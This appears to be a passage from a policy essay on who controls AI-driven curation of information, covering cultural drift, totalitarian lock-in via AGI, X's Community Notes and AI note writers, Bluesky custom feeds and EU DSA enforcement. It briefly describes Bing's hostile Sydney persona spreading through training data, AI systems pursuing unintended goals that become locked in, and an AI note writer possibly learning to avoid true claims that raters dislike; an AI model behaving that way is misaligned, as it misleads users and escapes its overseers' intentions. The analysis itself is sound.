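The argument about culture starts from the fact that beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them. A custom that destroyed its community tended to disappear with it, which limited the harm it could do. The next step is that AI systems increasingly create, choose and pass on culture. Ideas could then spread because AI systems process them easily, whether or not the ideas benefit people, and the resulting text would become training data for later systems. Harmful ideas might develop faster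 than societies could learn to resist them. The last step is that people can't use politics or their spending to reverse the trend, because AI has weakened their influence there too.

A pattern of behaviour can spread from one AI system to others through training data. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and both entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies then adopted the same character after a few lines of prompting. But companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour, presumably because customers don't want it.

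The weakest step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture is from AI carrying culture to people no longer having a say in which parts of it survive. As long as companies need human customers, people can reject what they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues expect this power to shrink as AI replaces human labour and people lose their income from work, so their argument about culture relies on their argument about the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. If AI badly damaged the economy and the state, it might also damage the industry that builds AI.

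This danger can arise without a central curator. Competition is a large part of the cause, since firms that keep people involved in decisions may lose to firms that don't. Rival curators could all drift towards whatever spreads best. A single curator with fixed aims might resist that pressure, which may be the best long-run argument for having one, although everyone would then have to live with those aims.

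### Rulers without an outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian governments have been short-lived mainly because of succession. A founder may be a fanatic, but his successors are often less committed. In a 2005 summary of the argument on Econlib, Caplan says that a regime that coexists with freer countries must either fall dangerously behind or expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their commitment. He therefore sees the greatest dangers in any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

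In his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (quoted on Econlib, 2008). Elsewhere in the chapter, he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. He admits these are guesses, but they show how much his argument depends on the survival of outside rivals.

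AI curation could weaken the restraint that Caplan describes. A regime could give its engineers foreign science while filtering out foreign politics, so it would no longer have to give up the science to keep out the politics. But the filter would also have to work on the ruler's heirs, who usually have the best chance of getting around it.

The weakest step is gaining control of the world. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would have to dominate a substantial part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. This long list of obstacles is less reassuring if overcoming the first removes most of the others. Suppose the first step has a 10% chance of success and each of the other three has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded. The overall probability is then 1.25%. If dominance instead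 made each later step 90% likely, the overall probability would be 7.3%.

### Goals that never change

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make lock-in possible for much longer periods, of millions of years or more. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. Computers can store a detailed statement of goals without loss. AI systems could then run an institution according to those goals, and consult preserved copies of the original systems whenever the statement was unclear. The AI systems would not age, so Caplan's problem of succession would disappear. If most of the world's economic and military power supported the institution at the start, it could defend itself against later threats.

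Storing the goals is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of an error at a given place before the next repair, and the repair software keeps the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With eleven, it is wrong less than once in a billion times. The same arithmetic favours ten independent curators over one, and it fails if something affects all the copies or all the curators at once.

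The argument requires AI systems to pursue the goals as intended, which nobody knows how to guarantee. But if they pursued other goals, those might be locked in instead, so the failure could affect which goals last more than whether any do. The political step is weaker, because governments and companies that distrust one another would have to hand over most of their power, or one of them would have to defeat the rest. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that lock-in is feasible under these conditions, but they do not argue that the conditions are likely.

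Even Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, is cautious about lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* on Cold Takes, he calls his own main discussion of the subject, which relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, "pretty hand-wavy".

A central curator would matter most before a government replaced its workers and soldiers with AI systems, while people could still refuse to hand over power. After that, the government would have much less need to persuade anyone. Controlling the news alone would not lock in a ruler's power, because he would still depend on people who might stop obeying him.

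### Why control may be weaker than people fear

Outside rivals also explain one of the failures Alicia Wanless describes. She and Bateman discuss how Charles I had only about twenty English printing presses to watch, but presses in Scotland, beyond his control, kept producing pamphlets. Wanless thinks controlling information is "nearly impossible" even with modern technology, because people keep talking to one another. She adds that many people already believe a harmful idea by the time anyone notices it, so a would-be controller has to change their minds as well as stop the idea from spreading.

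Her doubts also apply to a well-meaning curator. She compares information to any other product and expects little from adding good material that people don't want. Consistent with this, the field experiment that put reliable news into people's feeds did not improve their knowledge of the news. Most people might not use an impartial curator unless it were their only choice, and then it would no longer have to compete for their trust.

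But Wanless's examples are stronger evidence against complete control than against partial control. A curator that hides a fact from most people for a month can affect an election even if pamphlets or their modern equivalents reach the rest.

Farrell and Shalizi base their scepticism on how AI works. They call LLMs a "social technology" that, like markets and bureaucracies, reduces a complicated world to summaries people can act on. Every summary leaves something out, and people fight over what gets left out. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using LLMs will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope. Developers don't fully understand what a model discards, so they can't bias it very precisely. The same model may also give two officials conflicting guidance because they worded their questions differently.

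Farrell and Shalizi suggest that the worst outcome might resemble the film *Brazil* more than Orwell's *1984*. In the film, an insect jams a teleprinter and sets off a series of errors. Such errors are a good reason to doubt that a ruler could use an LLM to give a whole population exactly the beliefs he wanted. They are less of an obstacle to censorship, which does not need much precision. A filter could remove a forbidden subject even if it also removed thousands of harmless posts and annoyed many users.

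## Ways to divide or limit control over curation

If a society can't rely on AI being hard to steer, it can try to keep any one party from having full control over curation. X publishes corrections only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders supply its feeds, and the European Union sets legal duties for companies that rank posts.

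### Corrections that both sides accept

X launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first the notes with the most helpful ratings appeared under posts. This let partisans vote for their own side, according to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*. The company then adopted a formula, described in *Birdwatch* (2022), that looks for agreement between people with opposing views. It predicts how each person will rate each note:

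predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant is the same for every rating. The rater term is higher for people who rate most notes generously, and the note term is higher for notes that people rate well whatever their views. The software chooses all these values together so that its predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings. It estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, without data on who is on the left or the right, and in practice these viewpoints closely match political ideology, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

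X shows a note to everyone if its note term is high enough. The basic threshold in X's documentation is 0.40, and some notes must pass further checks. Suppose the constant is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (a rater term of 0), and viewpoints are −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Two invented notes each get ten ratings, eight of them helpful.

| Invented note | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Shown? |
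|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Liked by both sides | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-leaning one. The two sides count equally however many raters each has, so a party can't get a note published just by recruiting more supporters. The real formula also pulls the note term towards zero when a note has few ratings, which the table leaves out. In practice a note needs about ten ratings.

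A party can more easily get a note removed. If two of the four right-leaning raters who liked the second note changed their minds, its note term would fall to 0.3 and X would stop showing it. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that an account called Shadow of Ezra asked its subscribers on the messaging app Telegram, more than 160,000 people, to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day.

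### How many posts get a note, and how soon

Agreement is rare and slow. In the first four years, volunteers on X wrote about 1.6 million notes on about a million posts. Mohammadi and colleagues found that X displayed 8.3% of the notes, after an average of 26 hours, and that only 13.55% of the posts ever had a note displayed. Most of the other notes stayed undecided because too few people had rated them or the raters disagreed. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 attracted 90 proposed notes, more than any other post, but none reached helpful status.

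Notes reduce sharing once people can see them. Mohammadi and colleagues cite tests in which users who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post. They also cite an estimate that a note cuts reposts by nearly half, but that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience before its note appears. If a note halved the remaining 20%, it would reduce the post's total audience by 10%. Averaged over all posts with a proposed note, the reduction would be only about 1.4%, assuming posts with and without a displayed note would otherwise have equally large audiences.

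Notes help least on divisive subjects, where shared understanding is weakest. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that found 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never appeared. A note that both sides accept doesn't necessarily calm readers. They cite another study in which anger in the replies to a post rose by 13.2% after a note appeared.

A note can also only correct an existing post, so volunteers can point out that a video of a march for Maduro is old, but they can't use a note to tell people about an event that the feed has left out.

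### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting outside developers connect AI note writers, while human volunteers still decided which notes it showed. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a year later 86% more notes were reaching the public each day. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs X, and built the most productive AI writer. In June 2026 that writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one.

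Outside studies also find that raters like AI notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026 were good enough for X to show. This comparison probably favours AI, because AI writers work on posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and made a closer comparison, between its 1,614 notes and human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher.

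Ratings measure what people find helpful, which isn't always what is true. The best evidence on accuracy that Miller and colleagues cite is a 2024 study that found 97% of notes on Covid vaccines entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers.

AI has increased the number of notes more than it has sped them up. R Street found that the median AI-written note received a verdict after 6.0 hours and the median human-written note after 6.3 hours, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI writers have to wait until users show some interest in having a post checked. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when it was added to the largest list of posts open to AI writers.

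X's AI writer also makes many decisions before volunteers see anything. It drafts several notes, and other models discard those that raters seem unlikely to approve. Once raters can see a note, Miller and colleagues' software checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but if the first few raters dislike a correct note, the software may delete it before anyone else can judge it. Because X trains the writer on what raters liked, the writer might also learn to avoid true claims that one side dislikes.

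A few operators now write much of what volunteers rate. Soon after AI writers arrived, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes the public saw, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Keith Coleman, who runs the program at X, told Indicator that people clearly value the AI notes. Volunteers can reject bad notes, but they can only approve notes that someone has proposed. If X's AI writer ignored a subject, people or other AI writers would have to propose notes on it.

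Community Notes therefore reduces the risk that one party decides which corrections people see, but it leaves the ranking of posts to X. X could also raise the threshold or close the program at any time. It publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders could detect a change in the formula but not prevent it. A company can also easily replace one safeguard with another, as Meta did in 2025 when it ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes. That version does not cover adverts, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

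### Letting users choose the curator

Another approach is to let people replace the feed itself. Researchers use the term middleware for outside services that rank or moderate a platform's posts. Bluesky has offered feeds run by such services since 2023. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed operator's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, which recommends academic papers.

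By September 2026 Bluesky had more than 45 million users and 100,000 custom feeds, according to Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*. The number of feeds is a poor measure of how many people use them. Subscriptions are not public, so *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) had to judge the feeds' popularity by counting likes. Most of the feeds simply collect posts that contain certain keywords.

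Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 people who make feeds for Bluesky and two who build tools for feed makers. The feed makers are unpaid, and some pay for their own servers. Bluesky gives them less detailed data on what users do than it keeps, so they struggle to find out whether their feeds work well. Only a few have the skills to build anything more advanced than the standard tools allow. Bluesky users can choose among many curators, but most of those curators have far fewer resources than the company.

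LLMs could make it easier to build a feed by letting users describe what they want in ordinary language. In 2025 researchers tested such a system, called Bonsai, with 15 Bluesky users over several weeks. The participants found new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but using the system took more effort than they were used to. Bluesky's own AI-assisted feed builder was still in beta testing in September 2026. Neither project shows whether millions of people would use such a tool. Zhou and colleagues point out that people often can't say exactly what they want to see and would have to update their instructions as their interests changed.

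One user can afford to run an LLM on her own feed more easily than an unpaid feed maker can afford to run one for many users. At the price assumed earlier, a small LLM could read 50 posts of 100 tokens each for 0.05 cents, so refreshing a feed 20 times a day would cost about 3.65 dollars a year. A volunteer whose feed had 100,000 such users would pay 365,000 dollars a year and would probably need subscriptions, adverts or a sponsor, who could then influence the feed.

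On platforms that don't cooperate, users can reorder their feed with a browser extension, which is how researchers tested bridging rankers. But an extension that only reorders the feed can't add posts that the platform didn't select.

One objection is that most people will keep the default. X lets users choose a chronological feed, yet about three-quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the algorithmic one. They weren't a random sample of X's users, but the figure suggests that whoever sets the default keeps most of the influence. The minority who choose other feeds can still notice what the default leaves out and tell others, though the experiment with students in Beijing suggests that this information may not spread far unless people have a strong reason to pass it on.

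Critics also worry that letting people choose their feeds would bring back fragmentation, but this depends on what they choose. Many Bluesky feeds are about a hobby such as art or games, and someone who follows one can still agree with her neighbours about who won an election. A personal news feed could do more harm. If a user told an LLM to hide all criticism of her party, she would miss some true stories, and nobody else would see what her feed had left out. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who use custom feeds know different facts from those who keep the default.

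A platform could show everyone the same few important stories and let each user's curator fill the rest of the feed. Someone would still have to pick those stories, but users could check them against the rest of their feed.

Letting users choose among ranking systems reduces the power of any single system and makes it easier to leave a bad one. It does little for people who never choose, and its benefits depend on the platform continuing to give outsiders access. In January 2023 Twitter abruptly banned independent apps for reading its posts. Bluesky would find this harder because it uses an open protocol, a set of public technical rules that lets other companies build apps for the same network. But if Bluesky dropped custom feeds from its own app, users who wanted them would have to move to another app.

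### What European law requires

A law can impose duties that a company can't drop when they become inconvenient. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the EU's population. Four of the DSA's duties affect curation most directly.

| Duty | What the company must do | Main limit |
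|---|---|---|
| Disclose ranking criteria | Explain the main criteria, and why some count more than others, in its terms and conditions | It need not publish exact weights or the trained model |
| Offer a feed without profiling | Provide at least one version of each feed that does not rely on a profile of the user | Users can still keep the default |
| Assess risks | Examine at least once a year how its service, including ranking, could harm elections, public debate or free expression, and reduce those risks | The company makes the first assessment itself |
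| Share data with researchers | Give qualified researchers access to public data and, if a regulator approves their request, internal data | Researchers must apply and meet set conditions |

The first duty also applies to most smaller platforms. Its weakness is that a general description can stay true while the feed changes. A company that listed "how likely you are to reply" among its criteria could reorder everyone's feed by giving replies less weight, without changing the description.

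The feed without profiling may help new users more than existing ones, because existing users may keep following accounts the old feed led them to. This seems to have happened in the experiment on X.

Risk assessments and data access could reveal more than a description of a system alone, because they also cover its effects. Researchers who suspected a platform of reducing the reach of posts on one subject could use its internal data to check.

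### The record of enforcement

In December 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X 120 million euros, its first fine under the DSA. According to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, X had misled users with its blue checkmarks, failed to provide a usable archive of adverts, and restricted researchers' access to public data. None of these three violations was about how X ranks posts, although the finding on checkmarks does mention that X gives paying subscribers' replies more prominence.

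Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. X has six months to carry them out. According to dawn.fi's *X taipui EU:n ehtoihin sakkojen jälkeen* (2026), X will give qualified researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it with automated tools. These changes would make some outside audits cheaper and safer for the people who run them, but would not give auditors the trained parameters of Phoenix, X's ranking model.

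A second case could matter more for curation because it could show whether the Commission is willing to judge the effects of a ranking system as well as what a company discloses about it. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's recommendation systems and Grok, and the investigation was still open in July, according to dawn.fi.

Meta and TikTok have faced action too. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back to the default. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, brought the case, so enforcement does not depend on the Commission alone. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommendations. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026),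 by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online hate, focuses on risk assessments, children's safety and addictive design. These cases are more about how feeds treat their users than about who controls the news in them.

### Whether the law covers AI assistants

The DSA covers AI assistants only in part, because lawmakers wrote it for services that store, share or search for other people's material. It covers Grok inside X, since X must assess the risks of its own features. A separate assistant that searches the web might count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million threshold for the strictest rules, and the Commission began assessing whether to apply them.

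The law fits less well when an assistant answers from its training alone, because the text is the company's own product and there are no results to rank. Even when the assistant searches, the duty to explain ranking criteria might cover how it picks its sources but not how it words its answer. The assistant could then comply while calling the same event a "strike" to one user and an "invasion" to another.

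### Who checks the regulator

The DSA makes it harder for a company to keep its curation entirely secret, and a company can't withdraw from it without leaving the EU market. But a company can delay enforcement. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that the first case took two years to produce a fine. Governments can also weaken the law or enforce it selectively, for example under pressure from the United States, where some politicians call it censorship.

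That charge does not fit the first fine, which was for deception and lack of transparency and did not require X to remove anyone's opinions. The duty to reduce risks to public debate is easier to abuse. A government that decided what counted as such a risk could press every large platform to demote the same subject, and competition between platforms would then offer little protection.

The public can judge how regulators use this power only if it can read their decisions. The Commission did not publish its decision against X, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. When Alaphilippe's organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked why the Commission still had not published the decision, the Commission replied that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate.
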